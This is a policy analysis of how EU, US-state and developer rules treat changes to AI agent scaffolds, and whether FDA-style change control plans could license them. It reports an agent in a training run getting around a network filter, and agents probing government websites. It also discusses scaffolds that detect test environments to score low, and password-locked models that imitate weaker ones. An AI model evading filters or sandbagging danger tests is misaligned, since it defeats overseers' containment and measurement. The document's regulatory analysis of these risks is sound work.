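The same 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. The regulation did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for planned changes.

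A second trigger applies to high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. These systems are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The provider must then comply with all the high-risk rules, including the conformity assessment. A new scaffold could therefore bring an old recruiting system under the Act. The regulation's preamble mentions "any significant change to the design" but does not specify how large a change has to be.

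### When the builder becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, makes an outsider the provider of a high-risk system if the outsider puts its own name on the system, makes a substantial modification to it, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The first provider then stops being the provider of that system. This resembles the FDA's treatment of remanufacturers.

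The EU does more to give an outside builder the information it needs. The first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose the system's known limitations and failures, and give the builder, as the new provider, access for testing. But the first provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many developers of general-purpose systems will presumably specify this, leaving the builder to do the assessment with little help.

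The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with any company whose model, tool or service it uses. The agreement must set out what information and technical access the company will give the provider. A supplier of a free, open-source code interpreter is exempt, but the developer of an open-source general-purpose model must still have an agreement.

For general-purpose systems, whether a company has the duties of a high-risk system's provider depends much more on the purpose than on the technology. In one of CERRE's examples, a company sends CVs to a general-purpose system with a prompt template and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose. The programmer's sales agent is technically more advanced but has no high-risk purpose, so it doesn't bring those duties.

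Purpose is harder to identify when employees use a general assistant for many different tasks. Someone in the personnel department might ask it to summarize a CV, then to compare two candidates' experience. CERRE thinks it is unclear when such use becomes a high-risk purpose. Purpose is even harder to identify with an agent connected to all the company's systems, because it might start sorting applicants during another task even though nobody deployed it to do that. CERRE considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to such agents.

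The European Commission proposed a stricter approach in draft guidelines released for consultation on May 19, 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft also covers agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

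This could matter a good deal for change control. CERRE observes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare a later version with. If the final guidelines keep the strict approach, some general assistants will need an assessment, which will give them an authorized baseline. More likely, many providers will exclude high-risk uses carefully enough to avoid an assessment. The guidelines will not be binding, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on Article 25.

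### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply. The developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

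The European Commission explained in its *General FAQ* in 2025 that someone who modifies a model takes on these duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, a law firm's guide, explains that the Commission is concerned with modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Such changes are harder to measure than computation, so the Commission assumes one has occurred when the computation used for a modification exceeds the one-third threshold. A modifier that doesn't know the original model's figure and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

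The programmer's scaffold uses no training computation, so it can never reach the threshold, however much it improves the agent. Most fine-tuning won't reach it either, even when it makes the model much more capable.

The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies could build on existing models without taking on a developer's duties. This is sensible for paperwork, since few people would benefit if thousands of small companies each wrote a copyright policy for a model they had barely changed. A modifier above the threshold usually has to document only its own changes. If the model has systemic risk, though, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The rule makes sure that someone is responsible after a very large modification, but it does little to detect a small modification that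 makes a model dangerous.

The one-third rule also doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the developer builds from the same large training run remains the same model, so the developer's duties continue. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that they also continue when another company builds a product on the model. That company is responsible for the system, while the developer remains responsible for the model. The rule is the Commission's nonbinding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it and has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

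### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires developers that sign it to give the Commission a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable.

The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computation when the model runs, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the developer itself makes the change, such as giving all its customers a code interpreter, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report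 at least every six months, even if nothing has undermined the explanation.

This trigger suits scaffolds better than the one-third rule does, because it depends on the model's risks and covers causes other than training. But it applies only to the developer, so the retail company has no duty to assess or report its agent. One more sales agent with a code interpreter also wouldn't undermine the developer's explanation, especially if the developer had tested the model with similar tools. If somebody published a scaffold that made the same model much better at breaking into networks, the developer would probably have to update its report, but only after learning about the scaffold.

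### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train foundation models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

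The largest companies therefore write their own change triggers. Unlike a device manufacturer's change control plan, a developer's definition under SB 53 does not need approval, although anyone can read it and criticize it as too loose.

The retail company has no duties under SB 53 because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The model's developer has none either, because it hasn't deployed a modified version. If the developer offered the code interpreter itself, its duties would depend on how it defines a modified version, and on whether adding a tool counts as modifying a model when the weights stay the same.

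New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, and it too regulates the companies that develop frontier models. The test case would probably have the same result as under California's law.

### Developers' own policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents more explicitly than any of these laws. It requires OpenAI to assess every frontier model it plans to release, and any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, even if the system is used only internally. OpenAI must also reassess an existing model if a significant change in how it is deployed, such as a major new feature, means that the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.

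That last trigger is close to what a regulator would want for scaffolds, because it depends on whether the old evidence still holds. But it covers only OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI might have to reassess a model before adding a powerful code interpreter to its own products, while the retail company could connect one without any reassessment by OpenAI. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the wording may change.

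Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reassessed a model after a fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that includes better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model, which can include scaffolds. The six-month timer was crude but practical, because Anthropic didn't have to work out which improvement had mattered. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies instead on recurring Risk Reports, which can also cover new scaffolds.

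In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind also aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Adding a scaffold doesn't involve fine-tuning, so it wouldn't have started the three-month period, though the next round of tests might have included it.

A company can also restrict tool use directly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as well as other training and evaluation. Inference means running a trained model. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.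 OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI's wording implies that a model poses a different risk when it can use tools than when it only answers questions in text. But the pause was a reaction to incidents, and OpenAI alone decided when to start it and what it covered. The announcement also doesn't explain how to judge a particular new tool, so the programmer couldn't use the announcement as a change trigger.

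### Licensing and treaty proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the best-known licensing proposal, suggested that governments might require a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. It compared the deployment license to drug regulation, in which a company can sell a drug only after proper testing. It also cited a 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported having a regulator similar to the FDA approve certain AI systems in advance.

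They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI, where other rules seemed inadequate, and that it could be an excessive burden on the models of the time. A developer would keep its deployment license only as long as it met a set of safety standards. Under one proposed standard, the developer should repeat its risk assessment and update its safeguards if significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges. The proposal specifically mentions new techniques for improving a model after deployment, which include scaffolds.

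New information therefore triggers a reassessment, and nobody has to apply for permission to build a scaffold. The retail company could go ahead without telling anyone. If a scaffold turned out to give the model a dangerous ability, the model's developer would have to reassess the model, including for customers who had never used that scaffold. This approach avoids reviewing thousands of harmless agents, but someone has to discover the dangerous scaffold, and by then people may already be using it.

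In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, published a draft treaty to limit frontier AI development. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have inspectors monitor smaller ones down to 10²². The programmer's scaffold would not count toward either limit, because it involves no training. The draft would also restrict research into more capable AI methods. Designing a new type of scaffold might fall under that restriction, but connecting an ordinary code interpreter to an existing model probably wouldn't.

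### The test case under each rule

The table applies each rule to the programmer's sales agent, and notes where a small change to the facts would alter the result.

| Rule | Change trigger | Responsible party | Result for the test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, substantial modification (from December 2027 or August 2028) | An unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or modifies its assessed purpose | Whoever makes the change | No assessment; probably a new one if the programmer changes an assessed recruiting system |
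| EU AI Act, changed purpose (same dates) | A new purpose that makes a system high-risk | Whoever changes the purpose | No assessment; a full one if the company uses the agent to rank applicants |
| EU one-third guideline | A modification that uses more than a third of the original training computation | Whoever modifies the model | Never triggered, because a scaffold uses no training computation |
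| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to believe that the developer's explanation of why the risks are acceptable no longer holds | The model's developer, if it signed | Probably no update; one is likely if a scaffold reveals a dangerous ability |
| California's SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The model's developer | No new report |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | The model's developer | Probably no new report |
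| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new frontier model, a much more capable agentic system, or a significant change in deployment | OpenAI | No assessment; possibly one if OpenAI adds the tool to its own product |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0) | Recurring Risk Reports | Anthropic | No separate assessment; the next report may cover similar scaffolds |
| Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | Six times the effective computation, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Google DeepMind | No assessment |
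| Licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues | Significant new information about a model's capabilities | The model's developer | No assessment, unless the scaffold reveals a significant new capability |
| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Training above a computation limit, or restricted research | Whoever trains the model or does the research, under government enforcement | Probably allowed |

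## Whether a change control plan could license scaffolds

Under most of these rules, the retail programmer could connect the code interpreter without a new assessment. A licensing authority that wanted more control could use the FDA's method and review a model together with a list of future scaffold changes and the test each must pass. Companies could then make those changes without applying again.

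The design described here is hypothetical and meant to give the idea its best chance. The closest published proposal is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and on experiments to demonstrate each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card with the conditions of release, and any other deployment would be illegal. The developer would have to design the experiments with current scaffolds in mind, but the proposal has no list of scaffold changes approved in advance, which a change control plan would add.

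### The authorized baseline

The baseline for a medical device is one finished product. For a sanctioned model, it would need four parts.

The model version is the exact set of weights, which an inspector can identify by the file's digital fingerprint. The reference scaffold is the software in which reviewers tested the model, including its settings for memory and run length. GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores show why reviewers should use the strongest scaffold they can find.

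The tool permissions state what the model may do through other software and which actions need a person's approval. They should describe kinds of action, such as "read a database" or "pay refunds of up to $200", so a builder can switch to another database without a review. The deployment conditions state who may use the model and which filters and logs the developer must keep running.

Nobody could enforce the other three parts if the weights were public, so the plan works only when the developer, or a host it controls, runs the model on its own servers.

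### Translating the FDA's plan

The three parts of an FDA plan, including the four components of the Modification Protocol, have fairly natural equivalents.

| Part of an FDA plan | Equivalent for scaffolds |
|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | The kinds of change the plan allows, such as new prompts, added memory or longer runs |
| Modification Protocol: data management | Secret test tasks in a sealed environment, which builders can't see |
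| Modification Protocol: re-training | How a builder may tune the scaffold, with a ban on tuning it to score low on the danger test |
| Modification Protocol: performance evaluation | A maximum score on dangerous tasks |
| Modification Protocol: update procedures | Gradual release, logs, and a way to return to the previous scaffold |
| Impact Assessment | How the changes might interact, such as memory combined with longer runs |

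The main difference is that the embolism company has to show in its performance evaluation that its program scores high enough, while a builder would have to show that its agent scores low enough at tasks such as breaking into networks.

The authority could then sort changes by whether they might affect the agent's ability or its reach.

| Treatment | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | A redesigned screen, a repaired log, the removal of a tool | The change shouldn't add to ability or reach |
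| Allowed after a planned test | A new prompt, added memory, longer runs up to a set limit | The change may increase ability, but the permissions stay the same |
| Fresh review | A new kind of permission, the removal of a human approval step, fine-tuned weights, a score above the ceiling | The change extends the agent's reach, alters the model or reveals too much ability |

The two settings that greatly changed Astra's results would fall into the middle group. The retail company's payment connection would need a new review unless the baseline already allowed refunds of that size.

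### Three changes to one agent

Suppose the license sets a ceiling of 30 percent on a test of 200 tasks, in each of which the agent tries to break into a computer on a sealed network. A software company sells an agent that helps security teams find weaknesses in their own systems, and it wants to make three changes. (The numbers are invented.)

A score below 30 percent isn't enough, because the agent might have been lucky on these particular tasks. The company has to show that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is below the ceiling. If p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks, an approximate formula is:

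upper bound = p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a new prompt that scores 21 percent, this gives 0.21 + 1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 / 200), or about 0.27.

| Change | Tasks completed | Score | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 42 of 200 | 21% | About 27% | Passes |
| Longer runs with memory | 54 of 200 | 27% | About 33% | Unproven |
| Networked shell | 68 of 200 | 34% | About 41% | Fresh review |

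The company can release the new prompt and file the results.

Longer runs with memory have neither passed nor clearly exceeded the ceiling. The company could use a bigger test. To find how many tasks it would need at the same score, it can rearrange the formula, with c as the ceiling:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (c − p)²

With p at 0.27 and c at 0.30, n is about 841.3, so the company needs 842 tasks, over four times as many as before. Even then, if the agent's true success rate is 27 percent, the chance of passing is only about half, because its score is about as likely to come out above 27 percent as below. For an 80 percent chance, the company would need roughly 1,700 tasks. It should also fix the number in advance, because adding tasks until the bound fell below 30 percent would give it extra chances to pass by luck. The company might prefer to shorten the runs instead.

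A networked shell lets the agent type commands that reach other computers. The interval for its score runs from about 27 to 41 percent, so the true rate could still be below the ceiling, but under the plan reviewers must examine any change that scores above 30 percent. They would have to examine this one anyway, because it adds a new kind of permission. They might allow the shell only for customers who have proved that they own the network, or only if a person approves each command.

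To use the new prompt and the longer runs together, the company must test the combination. The ceiling stays fixed, so a series of small approved changes can't raise the permitted level.

The calculation assumes that the 200 tasks are an independent sample of the attacks that matter. If 50 of them are variations on one attack, the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

### Limits without an intended use

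FDA change control plans depend on the device's intended use, and a general-purpose model hardly has one. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls this problem potentially intractable for foundation models, because a regulator would have to identify all possible harms in advance.

A scaffold plan can avoid part of this problem by limiting dangers and permissions. If reviewers have good evidence that an agent can't break into networks and can't move money without approval, they don't need to know whether a company will use it for sales analysis or tax returns. The license wouldn't show that the sales analysis was any good, but the company can judge that itself. Existing regulators can deal with agents used in medicine or hiring.

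But somebody still has to list the dangers. Aviation regulators work out what could go wrong on a flight. For example, the pilots might lose consciousness, so FAA rules require an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit. The FAA can learn from decades of accidents, but general-purpose AI has a short history. *Certified Safe* warns of the "Lucretius problem", in which regulators write standards for the worst harm they have seen and assume that nothing worse will happen. It credits this point about AI to *An FDA for AI*, a paper by Ezell and Daniel Carpenter. Several abilities that look harmless could also be dangerous together.

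Limits on dangers are a workable substitute for intended use only when regulators already know which dangers they fear.

### Scaffolds that don't exist yet

When OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, nobody had published Language Agent Tree Search, the scaffold that later helped the model beat GPT-4 at programming, so no plan written then could have named it. But a plan could have covered any scaffold that calls the model repeatedly within a fixed budget. The danger test would have measured the scaffold's effect, and the builder's cleverness matters less if the authority judges that effect.

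A bigger problem arises after somebody publishes the new scaffold. The license still depends on scores from the old reference scaffold, and those scores now understate what other people can do with the model. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer periodically repeat their tests with the most advanced techniques available, and cites Language Agent Tree Search as an example of why this is needed.

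Suppose the approved model's score rises from 20 to 36 percent when it is retested with a new scaffold. No builder has broken the plan, but the evidence for the license is out of date. Suspending the license would shut down thousands of harmless agents. The authority could instead order the developer to cap the length of runs for most customers. That would be less disruptive, but it would work only if the cap lowered the score.

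The AI Now Institute found that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on the market. The same would probably happen to an AI licensing authority whose decision affected millions of users. It would help if the license specified in advance what the developer must do after a bad result on a repeat test.

### Too many builders

*Certified Safe* treats the number of firms as manageable because training a single frontier model might cost $1 billion by 2027, which few firms can afford. This reasoning doesn't apply to scaffolds, which a programmer can write in an afternoon. Carpenter and Ezell's worry about an industry "so large as to defy manageability" fits scaffold builders much better than model developers.

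Automating the danger test would help. The developer could run it as a service, so that a builder who submits a scaffold in the evening learns the next morning whether it passed. Companies that use the reference scaffold unchanged could skip the test. So could those whose agents run briefly and can only read data, if the developer checked a sample of them.

Automation would also let more bad scaffolds through by luck. A scaffold with a true rate of exactly 30 percent has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing. If 1,000 builders each submit one like that, about 25 will pass, and a person who wants a dangerous scaffold needs only one. The authority could use a stricter test for scaffolds that builders intend to publish.

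Builders could also avoid the plan by switching models. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities expected at the paper's licensing threshold would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. If the projection is roughly right, a builder who dislikes the plan will be able to move the scaffold to an unlicensed model that is nearly as good. Better plans can't fix this, because the problem is which models need a license.

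### The incentive to score badly

The embolism company wants its program to do well in testing, so it has good reason to set the test up properly. A scaffold builder would want its agent to do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, because doing badly means passing. The builder could get that result by leaving the agent's memory off, giving it too little time or writing a confusing prompt.

A scaffold could also be built to cheat, with a few lines of code that turn off its best features whenever they detect the test environment. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. *Certified Safe* notes that researchers have also shown that a model can be trained to imitate a weaker one until it receives a password.

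Its remedies include having regulators repeat a secret selection of the experiments and keep some of their own tests private. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers, since a Volkswagen employee was the first to tell regulators about the devices. Under a scaffold plan, the developer could compare the agent's behavior in the test with its records of ordinary use. Runs that last ten minutes in the test but six hours for customers would show that something is wrong.

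Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well because they will need the regulator's approval for future products. Developers that release several models a year probably have the same incentive. It is much weaker for a builder with one product, which is a reason not to let builders run their own danger tests.

Even honest testers can underestimate a model. Regulators could allow for this by setting the ceiling below the level that worries them, but nobody knows how large that margin should be when one change of harness can add 36 points.

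### Catastrophes that are too rare to count

A medical trial can count missed clots, but a regulator neither could nor would want to run a trial that counts catastrophic cyberattacks. In a passage that *Certified Safe* quotes, Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI doesn't fit "the world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which approval regulation works. The FDA has over a century of experience with drugs and an office of statisticians, and it may be able to calculate from past data how likely a drug is to cause heart problems.

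Other regulators do set limits for rare disasters. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards of a commercial space launch to 0.0001. Engineers can calculate this number from physical facts, such as where debris would fall. Nobody has a comparable model of AI misuse. A builder relying on testing alone would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails.

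The scaffold plan measures ability instead, on the theory that an agent that can't break into computers can't cause a catastrophe by doing so. This is reasonable, and it makes the test practical. But the ceiling on an agent's score doesn't correspond to any known amount of harm. The embolism company and the FDA know that the three-point loss of sensitivity they accept means missing up to 30 more of every 1,000 clots, whereas nobody knows how much the danger grows when an agent's score rises from 27 to 30 percent.

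*Certified Safe* suggests that regulators may be able to manage without precise figures, for instance by requiring developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The choice of 30 percent would still be a political judgment. A change control plan does less to answer this objection than any of the others.

### Finding enough reviewers

About 15 percent of Americans work in government, but only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates do, according to *Certified Safe*. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. A new AI authority would struggle to recruit a staff like that while competing with the companies it regulated.

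Change control plans reduce the number of reviews but make each one harder, because reviewers have to judge whether a test will work for scaffolds that nobody has built. A few very good reviewers would be enough if each developer submitted one plan per model. *Certified Safe* suggests bringing in academics for particular projects.

Fees could fund an AI authority. In 2024, companies' fees covered $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the FDA budgeted for the safety of medical products. But the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay these fees, which could give those companies leverage over the agency. An authority that depended on fees from three or four large AI developers would be in an even weaker position.

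### Who should hold the license

The retail company both builds and uses its agent, but the builder and the user are often separate firms. For example, a software company might build a customer-service agent on an approved model and sell it to 500 retailers. The authority could then license the model's developer, the software company, or each retailer that deploys the agent.

The model developer is the easiest to supervise because few companies develop frontier models, and they already test for dangerous abilities. The developer can keep the test tasks secret, which matters because thousands of builders shouldn't receive 200 realistic network attacks. It can also cut off a builder's access to the model if the builder breaks the rules. But the developer may not know what the tools do. A request to the model might show a tool called "send_refund" without showing that the software company has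 removed the limit on refund amounts. The developer may also sell agents that compete with the software company's, and it could delay a rival by testing its scaffold slowly.

The software company that builds the scaffold is most like a device manufacturer. It knows how the scaffold works and can repair it. Under the FDA's approach to remanufacturing, someone who significantly changes a product also takes on a manufacturer's duties. But licensing each builder would again require too many licenses, and many builders are too small to run serious tests.

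Each retailer knows best what its agent can affect, such as how much money it can pay out and whether anyone checks, but is the least able to assess the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes a similar criticism of a Texas bill that would have required users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for important decisions. Those users would have faced technical questions that expert researchers might struggle to answer, and some might have decided not to use AI.

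The developer should probably hold the license and the plan, and pass the relevant conditions on to builders by contract. The software company could then change its prompts within the plan, using the developer's test. If it wanted a permission outside the plan, it would apply for its own authorization and take responsibility for the result. The retailers would only have to respect the permission limits. This resembles the insulin systems, in which the controller's manufacturer checks that a partner's pump meets criteria the FDA has already reviewed.

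Its weak point is that the developer, a private company, would do much of the enforcement and might hesitate to cut off a customer that pays it $100 million a year. The authority would therefore need access to the developer's test records and the power to penalize the developer for ignoring violations.

### The debate over an FDA for AI

People have argued for longer about whether an AI authority should approve products at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the license. Among the other views AI Now Institute collected, Groth, Nitzberg and Russell favor FDA-style oversight of algorithms with different trigger points for different levels of scrutiny, much as the FDA has more power over drugs than over nutritional supplements. Thierer and Chilson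 call licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation".

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, examines what regulators of foundation models can learn from the FDA. Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, an interview about these lessons, presents the approval gate as a way for regulators to get valuable information before a risk spreads. The FDA built its own expertise through this contact with companies. The gate also requires the developer to prove that its product is safe and effective, whereas under current AI rules the regulator often has to prove that something is wrong.

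The AI Now Institute also thinks intervention may be most effective before a product is sold. A large technology company can treat fines as an ordinary expense, but a drug company can't sell a drug without approval. The institute thinks the FDA's approach applies most directly to finished applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for its purpose. For foundation models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

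This supports testing scaffolds but counts against attaching the license to the model. The customer-service agent is an application with a fairly clear job, so an FDA-style reviewer could test whether it handles refunds properly. Tests under the developer's plan would mostly skip that and cover dangers unrelated to customer service, so an agent could pass either review and fail the other.

Approval rules can also help people learn about the products they cover. The AI Now Institute argues that companies learned much more about how drugs work because the FDA demanded evidence before allowing sales. A change control plan for scaffolds might have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If hundreds of builders ran the same test before and after each change, regulators would soon know much more about which changes increase dangerous abilities.

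*Certified Safe* supports approval but grades 12 challenges to it as shallow, blurry or deep. It rates five as deep, meaning that approval may not work without significant further research. Two of the five are writing a complete list of safety requirements and designing experiments that show a model meets them. A change control plan for scaffolds depends on both, because it reuses a test and can't work until regulators have a good one.

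Another serious problem is secret deployment, in which a developer uses an unapproved model inside the company. A scaffold plan could miss this too, because the developer's own engineers may have the best scaffolds and the fewest restrictions.

### Regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly avoid the problem of sorting changes by regulating the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to this year. (Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science policy office.)

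They accept that scaffolds matter, which is one of their reasons for opposing rules triggered by a new model. Developers can create a "new" model by fine-tuning, combining or scaffolding old ones. A strict definition of "new" would require a report after every minor adjustment to the scaffold, while a looser one could easily miss an important change.

Instead, a covered developer might report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or add substantially to the risk of severe harm, whether the decision involved a new model, an updated one or a scaffold.

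Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs, because a developer runs its models continuously and keeps changing them. Approving an individual drug makes sense because what the manufacturer does after the drug leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. Regulators supervise banks as companies, since a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Company-level rules can also cover risks that no test of a scaffold would find, such as an employee sabotaging the safety systems.

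The comparison is persuasive for the developer's own products, but the rule about major decisions is still a change trigger. Someone at the company has to judge whether a new scaffold is likely to bring a "substantial capability gain", and the change in Astra's harness suggests that this can be hard to predict. At least the developer doesn't also have to decide whether the result is legally a new model.

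The approach also leaves out most scaffold builders. The company that sells the security agent probably doesn't spend $1 billion a year on AI research, and the retail company certainly doesn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as a benefit because it spares small firms and lets regulators focus on the largest risks. They concede that the approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. It may also fall short if a small firm finds a way to draw dangerous abilities out of a frontier model, although a developer that monitored its customers might notice and report this.

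Firms might try to stay under the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. According to the paper, courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and so few companies are near the frontier that such splitting would be obvious.

### What the FDA learned from Pre-Cert

The FDA has tried overseeing the firm through its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, launched in 2017 to see whether it could review software faster if it first established that the manufacturer was good at making it. O'Leary, an FDA official, said the aim was to replace an "episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous" and to make better use of what the agency could learn about an organization, RAPS reported.

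The final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes how this worked. FDA staff carried out "excellence appraisals" of volunteer companies, in person and remotely, covering 12 aspects of each organization, including risk management, change control and how it handled outside suppliers' work. They also identified 250 possible measures of a company's performance, in categories such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version of the software). They then put together mock applications, combining an appraisal with a shortened product review, to see whether these gave enough evidence to judge a device's safety and effectiveness, while the real applications went through the normal process.

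The pilot had only nine companies because a federal law on paperwork requires White House approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more. The FDA also limited formal use of the new approach to De Novo requests, which left it with few devices to study. If the FDA had authorized a device this way, the special controls written for the pilot would have applied to every later device that used that device as a predicate, including those from companies outside the pilot. The agency couldn't require participants to provide extra information, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare.

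The FDA concluded that the program was not practical under its existing legal powers. The program failed partly because of the law and its own design, so its failure doesn't show that appraising companies can't work. Early appraisals, for example, had no fixed criteria and produced results too vague to support regulatory decisions.

But the pilot also found, more generally, that an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A company with excellent procedures can still make a program that misses clots. The FDA also could not yet identify any devices, even low-risk ones, for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

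This is a problem for anyone who wants to oversee AI developers without looking at particular systems. An appraisal could show that the security-agent company tests carefully, keeps good records and can withdraw a bad update within an hour, but not whether a networked shell raises the agent's score to 34 percent.

The FDA still thought that good appraisals could reduce the number of product reviews and limit the rest to cybersecurity, clinical performance and other matters specific to the device. An AI authority could similarly appraise each developer's testing, security and record-keeping once, then monitor them. It would accept routine test results from developers that did well, and use its own reviewers only for new permissions and for scaffolds that scored near or above the ceiling.
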